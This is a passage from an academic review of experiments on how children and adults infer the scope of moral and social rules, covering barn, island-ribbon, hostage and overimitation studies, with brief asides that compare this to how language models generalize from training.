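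This still counts as an overhypothesis, and it supports the fourth prediction, that earlier rules shift expectations about new ones. It is weaker evidence about where the usual expectation of act-based rules comes from. The studies show that experience can shift this expectation, but experience could also shift an innate bias. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* rightly concludes only that the bias "might be acquired" from the preponderance of act-based rules.

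### Filling in what nobody mentioned

A learner who has worked out how far each rule reaches still needs a default for acts that no rule mentions. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, asked whether people can infer the right default from the kind of rules a teacher gives them. They assumed pedagogical sampling, in which the learner believes that the teacher knows the whole system of rules and passes on the most informative ones. Such a learner should infer from a list of prohibitions that everything else is allowed, and from a list of permissions that everything else is forbidden. Participants drew these conclusions in several experiments.

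Stegall and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 80 adults, using the four-barn farm described earlier. Participants read that the mice's rule book "has only two rules". The rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn for half of the participants, and forbade visiting either barn for the other half. Everyone then rated a visit to the green barn on three scales from 1 to 6.

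| Question about the green barn | Average after two permissions | Average after two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to visit? | 1.93 | 5.74 |
| Is it forbidden to visit? | 5.02 | 1.52 |
| Is it obligatory to visit? | 1.34 | 2.36 |

These are large differences, considering that both groups knew equally little about the green barn.

Part of the effect follows from the size principle. Suppose the red, yellow and green barns are all off limits, and a teacher picks two of the three prohibitions at random. She will name red and yellow one time in three. If only the red and yellow barns are off limits, she will name them every time. So even if she picks at random, her list favours "green is allowed" over "green is forbidden too" by 3 to 1. A helpful teacher is unlikely to leave out a prohibition that the mice need to know, so her silence about the green barn is much stronger evidence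 that it is allowed. By the same argument, if she lists the barns that are allowed, her silence about the green barn suggests that it is forbidden.

The permission result is limited evidence for the second prediction, that compliant examples yield broad prohibitions. Participants heard only about permitted acts and concluded that another act was forbidden, but they were told about these permissions rather than shown compliant behavior. If someone announces that mice are allowed in the red barn, the listener may well wonder where they are not allowed, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. Seeing a mouse walk into the red barn gives an observer no such reason to suspect a prohibition. Unlike observers of everyday conduct, the participants also knew that the rule book was complete and that there were only four barns, so the two permissions covered half of the possibilities.

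The experiments support the second prediction under favourable conditions, where a teacher speaks, the list is complete and the options are few. They don't show what people infer from compliant behaviour that nobody comments on. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to that case, because each example answer shows the model one acceptable thing to do without presenting it as part of a complete list of permissions.

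Nichols and Gaus also taught some participants one prohibition and one permission. In the ten-act example, these cancelled out and left the child undecided, but the participants still tended to infer that the unmentioned act was allowed. This suggests that they started with a bias towards liberty. That bias could itself be an overhypothesis, since most things people might do on an ordinary day are allowed.

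The tendency was weaker when the unmentioned act might cause harm. People therefore use more than the listed rules to fill the gaps, and they seem to consider what the rules might be for or what rules usually prohibit. This is sensible because wrongly assuming that an act is allowed does more harm if the act is dangerous.

### Are these distinctions innate or learned?

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people acquire moral rules with the help of an innate moral grammar. He reasons that children end up with finer distinctions than anyone teaches them, so part of that ability must be innate. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it resembles Chomsky's argument about language.

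Partington and colleagues favour a learning account, but they accept many of the facts cited against it. Outside the law, people rarely spell out the full scope of a rule. Studies of conversations between parents and young children suggest that parents seldom teach moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they usually say something like "no!" or "don't!". Yet people acquire fine distinctions about when they have a duty to rescue someone, which risks are unreasonable, and whether harming someone as a side effect is as bad as harming them on purpose. Even three-year-olds have a fairly subtle understanding of rules.

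Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* that children have more evidence than it seems, because the near-absence of scoldings for omissions is also evidence. May reports that Nichols explains the distinction between intended and foreseen harm in the same way. Intended outcomes are a subset of foreseen ones, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer the narrower rule.

This reply works only if the child already has both rules in mind, because the size principle ranks hypotheses but doesn't produce them. A child who couldn't yet tell opening a gate from leaving it open couldn't compare the two rules. So a nativist can accept everything Nichols says about statistics and still hold that the distinctions are innate. Both sides need the learner to start with some concepts, and the remaining dispute is whether she also starts with a preference among the rules those concepts make possible.

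*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that people judged violations less wrong, and less deserving of punishment, when they resulted from omissions. This held in every domain tested, including theft, littering, flag-burning and cannibalism. The distinction between means and side effects was less consistent. People judged side effects less bad than means for every violation when they had to choose which was worse, but for only about half when they rated how wrong each case was. The breadth of these distinctions doesn't show whether they come from an overhypothesis about rules in general or from an innate grammar, because both would apply to unfamiliar domains. The results are harder to explain if the distinctions come from a special horror of violence, because the distinctions also appear in nonviolent cases.

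May accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones, since many everyday wrongs, such as leaving dishes unwashed, are omissions. Nichols can allow for this, since even one scolding for an omission rules out a rule that covers only actions. But if such scoldings are common, children have less reason to expect the next rule to cover only actions.

May's examples are a weaker objection to the theory's account of whose responsibilities a rule covers. Someone who leaves her own dishes in the sink breaks the rule about dishes, but someone who ignores a flatmate's dishes usually doesn't. The rule covers omissions, yet it still concerns only a person's own responsibilities. Similarly, people often break promises by failing to do something, but "keep your promises" doesn't require anyone to make other people keep theirs. The size principle can explain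 why children don't take on responsibility for other people's promises and dishes, even if many of the rules they learn cover omissions.

May also questions how much depends on the dispute. Nichols thinks act-based rules are common because they are easy to follow and enforce. A nativist could say that evolution favoured them for the same reason. Nichols answers that it matters where the rules come from, partly because people who learned their rules from evidence can revise them when the evidence changes, whereas an innate grammar might make revision harder.

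May agrees that people can revise the scope of their norms but doubts that they always do it by statistical learning. Americans' attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations. May suggests that this happened largely because people's children, friends and colleagues came out. A mother who respected her daughter's relationship found it hard to keep condemning others like it, and resolved the inconsistency by accepting them all. On this account, her norms came to include more people without anyone showing her new violations or telling her a new rule. None of the five predictions covers this kind of change.

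### Rules learned from feedback

Parents can also shape behaviour through rewards and punishments. Nichols doubts that children learn most moral rules this way, since a parent can simply tell a child the rule. May thinks children learn the rule from what they are told and its exceptions, such as white lies, from experience.

Some experiments with adults support a role for experience of this kind. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* gave people a series of 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with weighing costs and benefits. On the first dilemma, about half chose each option. For some participants the cost-benefit choices then turned out well, and for others the rule-following choices did. Choices shifted more in the first group. The paper offers an explanation based on scope. Weighing costs and benefits is one strategy that applies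 to every dilemma, but the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next, so someone who did well by keeping a promise, for example, has learned little about whether to tell a lie.

Another experiment taught people rules they could not have met before. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), kidnappers hold two groups of hostages and let the participant save one group. Each group appeared as a picture of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the dots. Some participants got the feedback "correct" when they saved the group with more dots, and others when they saved the group with fewer dots but more people in each dot. A third set got no feedback. In all 30 learning trials, both choices saved the same number of people.

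Participants who got feedback learned the rules well. In the first experiment, with 130 adults, they kept using the rules in 20 further trials without feedback. In the second, with 240 adults, the groups in the later trials differed in size. When the learned rule favoured the smaller group, participants followed it 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations less than before.

However, they did not drop the rule entirely. The following figures come from the trials in which the larger group always had fewer dots.

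| Training | How often participants saved the larger group |
|---|---|
| Feedback favoured fewer dots | 96% |
| No feedback | 89% |
| Feedback favoured more dots | 66% |

Only 30 trials of learning a rule about dots led some participants to save fewer hostages. Those who had learned the conflicting rule chose to save the smaller group about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for those who got no feedback. Choices varied widely among those who had learned the rule, and the better they had learned it, the less often they saved the larger group (a correlation of −0.63).

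*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* interprets the shift as evidence that people's moral preferences are flexible, but it may instead reflect the scope of the rule participants learned. Every learning trial involved groups of equal size, so the feedback fitted two rules equally well: "always save the group with more dots" and "if the groups are the same size, save the one with more dots". A participant who learned the second rule and then saved the larger group didn't abandon the rule, because it didn't cover the new trials. Choices alone can't distinguish this participant from one who learned the first rule and decided that lives mattered more, although asking both to state the rule might.

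The same ambiguity arises when a developer trains a language model on cases where a constraint never conflicts with anything important. If the model later ignores the constraint in a case with such a conflict, it may have overridden the constraint or learned a version that doesn't cover such cases.

### What adults can show about children

Most of these results come from adults tested online, who have had decades of experience with rules. Participants in the barn experiment were 34 years old on average, and those in the hostage experiments were in their early fifties. If such people infer an act-based rule from one violation, they may be using an expectation they were born with, learned in childhood, or picked up as adults, for example from reading contracts at work.

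Studies of adults can still show that people are capable of an inference and that it responds to evidence as the theory predicts. This makes a learning account possible, which matters in the dispute with the nativists. To show that children learn this way, researchers would have to find the same sensitivity to evidence at the ages when children acquire the rules, and show that children's expectations depend on the rules they have encountered. Adults may in some ways be a better comparison than children for language models, since a model has also processed a vast amount of material about rules before its first demonstration.

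The barn experiments compared adults and children directly, and their answers differed. Of 34 children aged four to six who heard that mice may enter the red and yellow barns, 23 said that the green barn was not okay, a majority just short of statistical significance. Of 35 who heard that the red and yellow barns were not okay, 25 said that the green one was okay. Most children in each group therefore gave the same answer as the adults, but in the prohibition group older children did so more often than younger ones.

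*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports on 120 children, the number Stegall and colleagues had planned to test, and 115 adults. Children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about the unmentioned case until age five. The youngest children seem to treat unmentioned acts as forbidden even when a teacher lists only prohibitions, whereas adults take such a list to mean that everything else is allowed.

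A child who reasoned about the teacher as adults appear to do would not make this mistake. Stegall and colleagues note that young children may be so restrictive with obligations because they enforce norms strictly and often confuse what people ought not to do with what they cannot do. Both tendencies could apply here too. Culture may also affect the adults' answers. The adults in the earlier barn studies were American, and Stegall and colleagues suggest that people from societies with tighter norms might be less likely to assume that anything the rules don't mention is allowed.

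## Experiments on which people a rule is taken to cover

Rules leave unstated which people they cover, as well as which acts. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages. Milder cases are common. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till, and only construction workers may operate jackhammers. A child who hears one person told "don't" has to work out who else the rule applies to.

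### Four violations on an island

Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." That group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the island's population, depending on the version. In the 20 percent version, for example, 7 of the 20 Glerks and 28 of the 80 Hibbles wore ribbons, and all four violators were Glerks.

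Participants then judged whether three other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule: one from the violators' group, one from the other group, and a visitor to the island, a purple, spiky creature called a Zorg. They also wrote down the rule in their own words, then repeated the procedure with hats.

The researchers counted a set of answers as parochial if the participant applied the rule only to the violators' group, and as most inclusive if the participant applied it to all three creatures. They left out the 12% of trials that didn't fit any of their categories.

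| Violators' group as a share of the island | Parochial answers | Most inclusive answers | Inclusive rule in participants' own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 37% | 33% |
| 80% | 43% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% | 19% | 71% | 78% |

As the size principle predicts, participants more often thought the rule applied only to the violators' group when that group was small. But these parochial answers fell by only 11 percentage points as the group grew from a fifth of the island to four fifths, and by another 24 points when there was no second group. Participants' answers may therefore have depended partly on whether a second group existed.

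### How far the evidence should have moved them

If the rule binds everyone, the violators are drawn from all the ribbon-wearers on the island, so in the 20 percent version each has a one-in-five chance of being a Glerk. If the rule binds only Glerks, each violator is certain to be one. Four Glerk violators therefore favour the parochial rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1, provided the draws are independent. The ratio falls to 16 to 1 when the group makes up half the island, and to about 2.4 to 1 when it makes up 80 percent.

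Strictly speaking, the draws were not independent, because the video showed four different Glerks and only seven wore ribbons. Correcting for this raises the first figure to about 1,500 to 1 and the last to about 2.6 to 1, so the simpler calculation, if anything, understates the contrast.

An unbiased learner, who starts out undecided, should almost never think the rule binds the other group in the 20% version, but adults thought so 28% of the time. Adults also gave more inclusive answers than the unbiased learner at every other group size. Partington and colleagues call this tendency an inclusive bias.

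The natural explanation is that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), the first report of the adult experiment, modelled learners whose starting odds in favour of an inclusive rule ranged from 2 to 1 to 200 to 1. The table applies the two extremes to the question of whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group is breaking the rule.

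| Violators' group as a share of the island | Learner who starts undecided | Learner who starts at 2 to 1 for "everyone" | Learner who starts at 200 to 1 for "everyone" | Adults who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 93% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 45% | 99% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 99.5% | 71% |

The learner who starts at 2 to 1 is close to the adults in the bottom two rows but far off in the top two. The learner who starts at 200 to 1 is close only in the top row. No single starting point fits all four rows, because the adults' answers changed too little from row to row. A single violation should have changed the odds by a factor of 4, and going from a 20 percent group to an 80 percent group should have changed them by a factor of 256. If we read the adults' percentages as degrees of confidence, their odds changed by a factor of only about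 2.4 between those two groups.

So the adults leaned towards inclusive rules and made little use of the evidence. They may have treated the four violators as one demonstration, since a single video presented them together. They may also have suspected that whoever made the video had chosen a group first and then pointed at its members. In that case, as with the slips drawn from a hat, the violators' shared group would not be evidence about the rule. Or the averages may combine two kinds of participant, some who paid attention to the groups and others who thought "no ribbons" and never considered that the rule might depend on who was wearing one.

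Answers about the visiting Zorg suggest that the adults considered more than the two rules in the model. In the 20 percent version, they applied the rule to the Zorg 42% of the time, but to Hibbles, the island's other group, only 28% of the time. If the only options were "Glerks" and "everyone", the rule should be no more likely to cover a Zorg than a Hibble. Perhaps participants noticed that 28 Hibbles wore ribbons and that the video had not flagged any of them. They had no such reason to exempt Zorgs.

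### Why a learner needs some inclusive bias

Learners need some initial bias towards inclusive rules to learn them when all the violators they see come from one group, because the size principle then favours a rule for that group over a rule for everyone. Without that bias, a child who had only ever heard her own family scolded for stealing could never conclude that the neighbours must not steal either. Xu and Tenenbaum noticed the same problem with learning words. If a learner found every possible hypothesis equally plausible at the start, the best one would cover only the examples she had seen.

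Partington and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the bias. People may hold an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless they learn otherwise. Or they may give the inclusive rule extra weight after seeing the evidence, much as they tend to favour simple explanations, since "no ribbons" is simpler than "no ribbons on Glerks". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Teaching people several parochial rules first, as Ayars and Nichols did with outcome-based ones, could test the first.

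Either way, the bias fits poorly with part of Nichols's theory. According to May, the theory holds that learners tend to infer narrow scope, including parochial rules, unless they get evidence otherwise. In the island scenario, many people chose a wide rule despite having evidence for a narrow one, which in one version was very strong.

### Younger and older children

Partington and colleagues repeated the experiment over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20 and 80 percent versions. The seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults. Their answers were parochial in 33% of trials when the violators came from the small group and in 18% when they came from the large one. For the five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8% and 15%. In the 20 percent version, 62% of the younger children's answers applied the rule to all three creatures, compared with 24% of the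 older children's.

Young children may look inclusive in these figures because they tend to answer "forbidden", not because they expect rules to bind everyone. The scoring used only creatures wearing the ribbon or hat, so a child who said "against the rule" every time would count as most inclusive. In the barn experiments described earlier, the youngest children also tended to say that an unmentioned act was forbidden. The same habit could explain both those answers and their apparent inclusiveness about Glerks.

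The children's wordings of the rule count somewhat against this explanation. Of the rules the researchers could interpret, 55% were inclusive, such as "No hats allowed", and 38% were parochial. Parochial wordings were also more common when the violators came from the small group (45%) than when they came from the large one (31%). However, these figures combine all four ages, and older children gave more parochial wordings.

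Strictness can't explain the adults' inclusive bias, because adults in the barn experiments took a list of prohibitions to mean that everything else was allowed.

### Do people read rules off groups?

Many psychologists think that learners limit rules to groups without weighing statistical evidence. On this view, which Partington and colleagues call the automatic group bias account, merely noticing a social group leads people to treat its habits as rules for its members. The usual argument for it is that people did better when they coordinated with those around them, so natural selection favoured a readiness to adopt local customs and to learn from people who shared their ethnic markers.

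The psychologist Steven Roberts and his colleagues tested children with Hibbles and Glerks before the island experiment used them. They told children, for example, that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, then asked about a Glerk eating red berries. Most children said this was "not okay", although nobody had mentioned a rule. University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that the tendency declined between the ages of four and thirteen, and that adults did not make the same judgments.

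Adults may still do something similar outside such experiments. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey across 30 European countries in which people who thought a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, was more common also tended to rate it as more justifiable. This is weak evidence that people infer that a behaviour is justifiable from how common they think it is, since those who dodge taxes have reason to believe both.

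In three studies with 124 children aged three to nine, Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that the children saw harm within a group as a breach of obligations that members inherently have to each other, but saw harm between groups as a breach only of explicit rules. Yeshiva University describes later work by Chalik and Yarrow Dunham in which four- and five-year-olds who learned new moral rules assumed that the rules mattered especially within groups. Chalik and Rhodes have since argued that children expect every norm to apply only within some category of people.

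The island experiment counts against the claim that noticing the groups is enough to produce a parochial rule. The two groups wore ribbons equally often, and only their sizes varied. If the claim were right, the size of the violators' group should not have mattered. But it did matter, at least to adults and older children, and the youngest children mostly applied the rule across groups.

But the experiment was a weak test of the group bias, because the Glerks and Hibbles on the island had the same habits. Roberts's participants, by contrast, heard that the groups behaved differently. The results therefore leave open whether people turn real differences in custom into separate rules. The findings of Rhodes and Chalik are even less comparable, because they concern whom a rule protects, and wearing a ribbon harms no one.

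Partington, Nichols and Kushnir had already replied more directly in 2021. Their meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, combined 40 effect sizes from studies of 1,369 children aged four to thirteen. They argue that earlier researchers mismeasured bias by comparing children's answers with chance instead of with what the evidence made most probable.

Suppose the evidence in a study favours a narrow (parochial) rule by 3 to 1, and 65% of children choose that rule. The children seem biased towards narrow rules if the baseline is the 50% expected by chance, but slightly biased towards inclusive ones if it is the 75% that the evidence supports. The meta-analysis used the evidence as its baseline and found no bias towards narrow rules. Its results were consistent with either rational learning or a bias towards inclusive rules.

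This shows that children who give parochial answers need not have a tribal bias, though they may still have one. The result depends on how much evidence a sentence like "Hibbles eat red berries" provides, which is hard to quantify because people accept some sentences of this kind that are true of nearly all members of a group and others that are true of only a few. If the sentence is weak evidence about what Hibbles must do, the right standard for judging the children's answers is close to chance, and the answers again look biased.

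More recent work suggests that people do weigh a group's behaviour as evidence. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* (2026), participants who saw just one member conform thought that a norm was more likely than not. When some members deviated, participants thought a norm was more likely if a larger share conformed. A simple reflex triggered by noticing a group would not explain why the share mattered. However, participants judged only whether a norm existed, not whether it also bound outsiders.

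### Agreement as evidence that a claim holds for everyone

A learner can also ask whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a group or point of view. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, proposed that people answer this partly by looking at how many others agree. Participants in their experiments were more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when told that the vast majority agreed with it than when told that a bare majority did, according to the description by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*.

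This can be reasonable. Suppose each person finds the right answer 90% of the time when a claim has a single right answer, and is equally likely to hold either of two views when it doesn't. If ten people all agree, the evidence favours a single right answer by about 180 to 1. If they split six to four, it favours the relative reading by about 36 to 1.

In the final study, the participants who rejected universal truth held a moderate form of relativism, in which highly unusual positions are still mistaken. Sytsma and colleagues compare this to the seasons. The season depends on where one lives, but if 49% of people say it is summer, 49% say winter and 2% say autumn, someone in the 2% has reason to reconsider.

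The calculation assumes that people form their views independently. If the other nine of the ten people copied the first, their agreement would not be evidence. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that the inference itself threatens this independence. People who think a claim has one right answer have a reason to adopt the majority's view. This produces more agreement, which then looks like evidence that there is one right answer.

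Simulations by Sytsma and colleagues illustrate how strong this effect could be. In each, 1,000 simulated people sampled one another's opinions. Universalists, who believed in a single right answer, switched sides when they estimated that at least 70% disagreed with them. Relativists kept their opinion unless near-unanimity first turned them into universalists. When everyone started as a universalist, the population quickly reached complete agreement unless it began almost evenly split. When everyone started as a relativist, it reached agreement only if it began with a clear majority, roughly two thirds or more. These results depend on the rules the researchers chose for the simulated people, and real people may behave differently.

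A rule can also be universally true without covering everyone alike. Everyone may agree that only cashiers should open the till, but the rule binds customers and cashiers differently. Consensus therefore helps a learner judge whether outsiders who reject a rule are mistaken, but she needs other evidence to work out whom it covers.

### Why people and acts may differ

The island results modestly support the first prediction, that labelled violations lead learners to infer narrow prohibitions, as it applies to which people a rule covers. The effect was in the predicted direction but far smaller than the theory implies. The evidence also comes from only one kind of rule, about clothing, in a made-up society to which the participants did not belong.

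Learners may not infer which acts a rule covers in the same way that they infer which people it covers, because they seem to expect rules to be narrow about acts but broad about people. In the experiments on acts and outcomes, people inferred a narrow, act-based rule from one violation, although on a simple count it favoured that rule by only 2 to 1. In the island experiment, more than a quarter of adults still applied the rule to the other group after four violations that favoured a narrow rule by 625 to 1. If these expectations are overhypotheses, a child's experience could explain the difference. She may hear mostly about things people did, and so learn that rules concern acts. She may also hear the same "don't hit" addressed to her brother, her cousins and the children at school, and so learn that rules apply to everyone.

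Evidence is also easier to count when the question is which people a rule covers. A participant could see that Glerks were a minority on the island, whereas it is unclear which omissions to count under an outcome-based rule.

The kind of rule probably also affects which people learners take it to cover. Partington and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that children treat moral norms as binding across groups and conventional norms as binding only within a group. This doesn't imply that children also read moral rules as forbidding omissions. Similarly, a developer who finds that a language model applies a safety rule to every user still doesn't know whether the model treats the rule as requiring it to prevent harm that others cause.

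In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children in middle childhood briefly observed how generously or selfishly people behaved in an unfamiliar social environment. The children extended what they learned to kinds of behaviour they had not seen, but they acted on it only in that environment.

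## What children infer from a single demonstration

In most of the experiments described so far, someone told the participants that a rule existed or that somebody had broken it. In everyday life, children often see an adult do something without anyone mentioning a rule. They have to decide whether there is a rule before they can work out how broadly it applies.

### One action and a puppet

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In one, an adult found junk on the child's chair and put it in a trash bag. Later, an adult rummaged in the bag, laughed at what was inside, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. A hand puppet was "asleep" and missed this. After the child had a turn with the objects, the puppet woke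 up and moved the shell slightly differently, by putting the wood on top of it and pushing.

For a third of the children, the adult made eye contact, said "Look!" and demonstrated the action for them. For another third, a stranger at a nearby table did it deliberately without paying attention to the child. For the rest, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!". The other experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the adult's own bag and some of the tools looked as if they were made for a purpose. Each child saw four actions, and the researchers counted how many times the child protested when the puppet did something different.

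| How the adult acted | Average protests out of 4, objects from her own bag | Average protests out of 4, junk from the trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| For the child's benefit | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents, and it made no significant difference whether the adult had performed the action for their benefit. Schmidt and colleagues call this tendency to see norms where there are none "promiscuous normativity". The adult with the trash bag was plainly improvising, so a child who told the puppet "You should not do it this way!" was wrong about whether there was a rule, not about its scope.

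Protest was uncommon, though. Children protested less than a quarter of the time even when the adult demonstrated an action with junk for their benefit. The researchers suggest that some children were too shy to protest, but they had already excluded the few who never helped or corrected the puppet during a warm-up.

They also counted responses as protest when the child didn't mention right or wrong. A child could protest by saying "Push it with this one!", by showing the puppet the adult's way, or by telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. She might do any of these because she liked the adult's way better. The comparison with accidents doesn't rule this out, because a child who hears the adult say "Oops!" also has less reason to like what the adult did.

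### What teaching adds

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) found that teaching made little difference to whether children protested, but it might still affect how firmly they believe in the norm. *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) tested this by having five puppets, one after another, perform the action differently from the adult.

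In one task, the adult said "Now I'm daxing" and used a paddle to push a block across a board into a gutter. Each puppet then tipped the board so that the block slid in. Half of the 48 three-year-olds had seen the adult demonstrate the action for them, and half had watched a stranger do it for her own purposes. Both groups heard a name for the activity, which is itself a hint that there is a proper way to do it.

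The two groups reacted similarly to the first puppet. With the second, children who had received a demonstration used words like "should" or "wrong" an average of 0.42 times across two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. From the third puppet on, the groups did not differ significantly.

Butler and colleagues conclude that teaching strengthens the norm children infer, so that they defend it for longer despite evidence that others do things differently. The effect appeared with only one of five puppets and was narrowly significant (p = 0.038), but the researchers had predicted it for that puppet.

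### Rules that hold only inside a game

A child who merely prefers the adult's way should object to a different way in any context. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tested this with a game called daxing. Players rolled a half-red, half-blue block, and could put a block through a matching hole in a wall only when the blue side came up. After 24 three-year-olds had learned to play, a puppet arrived. In one condition it announced that it would dax too, and in the other that it would build instead. In both, it then started building with the blocks.

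The puppet did the same thing in both conditions, but the children protested far more when it had said it was playing the game. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern with a simpler game, although they gave the puppet orders instead of telling it what was right or wrong. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) tied a game to a place, so that an ordinary use of an object was a mistake in one location and fine in another. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite this work as evidence that three-year-olds protest only where the act is a mistake.

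So young children can limit a rule to its proper context. But the adult in the daxing study had named the game and explained its rules, so the children didn't have to infer that limit from a demonstration.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies provide limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a bishop sideways has stopped playing chess properly but hasn't wronged anyone. The objection applies less to the snail-shell experiment, where nobody mentioned a game, though the children may still have thought they were watching one.

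### Copying useless steps

Children also copy steps that achieve nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first tried to train 63 children aged three to five not to do this. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers and praised the children for spotting "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again using some needless steps, and left the room while the child tried to get the turtle out.

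The children performed the needless steps much more often than a comparison group who opened the objects without seeing the demonstration. Those who had been best at spotting needless steps were just as likely as the others to copy them.

Lyons and colleagues think that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object to be causally necessary. If so, children should copy the steps even when they are trying not to. The researchers tested this in three ways:

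- They told the children that the study was over, and the experimenter then asked for help in a hurry: were the turtles back inside? Copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. For the third it fell, but remained about four times as common as in the comparison group.
- They warned 29 other children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra", and told them to leave it out. This did not reduce copying either.
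- They used an object with two halves, and the experimenter performed the needless step on one half and the necessary step on the other. Children copied much less when nothing connected the halves, so that the needless step could not have affected the half with the turtle.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) favour a different explanation in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*. Children may know that a step is causally useless but see it as part of the proper way to do things. In football, for example, throwing the ball into the net gets it there but doesn't count as a goal.

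On this view, copying should depend on what children think the activity is, and several studies that Keupp and colleagues review found that it does. Children copy less when an adult asks them to open a box than when the adult says "This is how daxing is done". They also copy less when nobody is watching, or when the useless step would destroy something valuable that belongs to someone else. They criticise a puppet for skipping the step when they think it belongs to a convention, but not when the aim is just to get the reward. This is hard to explain if children simply believe the step is necessary to get the toy out.

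The normative explanation can also explain the result for the object with two halves, since a step performed on a separate object may look like a separate activity. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at Edinburgh Zoo that fits the explanation less well. A researcher posing as a visitor used some needless steps to get a reward out of a puzzle box disguised as a public exhibit. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of those steps, although nobody taught them or pressured them to conform. They may have assumed that an exhibit has a proper procedure, or they may have copied a method that worked without checking which parts mattered.

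Both explanations are probably right about some cases. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind models equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew there was more than one solution. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, warn that studies differ so much in their tasks, scoring and set-up that it is hard to draw general conclusions about the causes.

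How researchers score copying also limits what these studies can show about scope. As Marin and colleagues point out, most studies record only whether a child performed a step, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times. Lyons and colleagues did look at how children performed a step. When the experimenter turned a wire cage using an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied the needless turn found an easier way to do it. These children treated the turn as required but not the handle, much as Hart's boy may decide that taking off his hat matters but which hand he uses does not.

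### Whether there is a rule, and how far it reaches

The experiments measure different things, and only some of them bear on scope.

| Study | What the adult said about a rule | What the children's behaviour measures |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Nothing | Whether they think there is a proper way that also binds the puppet |
| Butler and colleagues | Nothing, but she named the activity | How long they defend that way |
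| Rakoczy and colleagues | Explained the rules of the game | Whether they apply the rules outside the game |
| Lyons and colleagues | Nothing | Which steps they copy, not whether they think others must |

In the snail-shell experiment, children saw one way of moving the shell and objected to another that was only slightly different. The size principle can't explain this by itself, although the result seems at first to strongly support the second prediction, that compliant examples yield broad prohibitions.

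Suppose there are ten ways to move the shell, and a child thinks there is a 30% chance that a rule requires one of them, though she has no idea which. She then sees an adult push it with the wood. An adult who was free to choose would do this one time in ten, and if there is a rule, the chance that it would require this way was also one in ten. The child should therefore still think there is a 30% chance of a rule, though she now knows what it would require. If a second adult independently moved the shell in the same way, her confidence that there is a rule should rise to 81%.

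A single action can be good evidence of a rule if people would rarely choose it freely. If only one free adult in a hundred would push the shell with the wood, seeing it once should raise the child's confidence that there is a rule from 30% to 81%. The actions in the experiment were odd, but the adult was laughing and playing with junk, which explains the oddness without any rule. Children who inferred a norm anyway probably started with a strong expectation that deliberate actions follow rules.

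The experiment also provides little evidence of how broad a prohibition the children inferred. The puppet tried only one alternative to each action, so a child who objected may have thought that every other way was wrong, or only that the wood shouldn't go on top of the shell. To find out, researchers would need to have the puppet depart from the demonstration in other ways, such as by using a different hand, tool or speed.

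The protests show that some children extended the norm to someone other than the person they had watched. This fits the inclusive bias in the island experiments.

### Is the expectation inborn?

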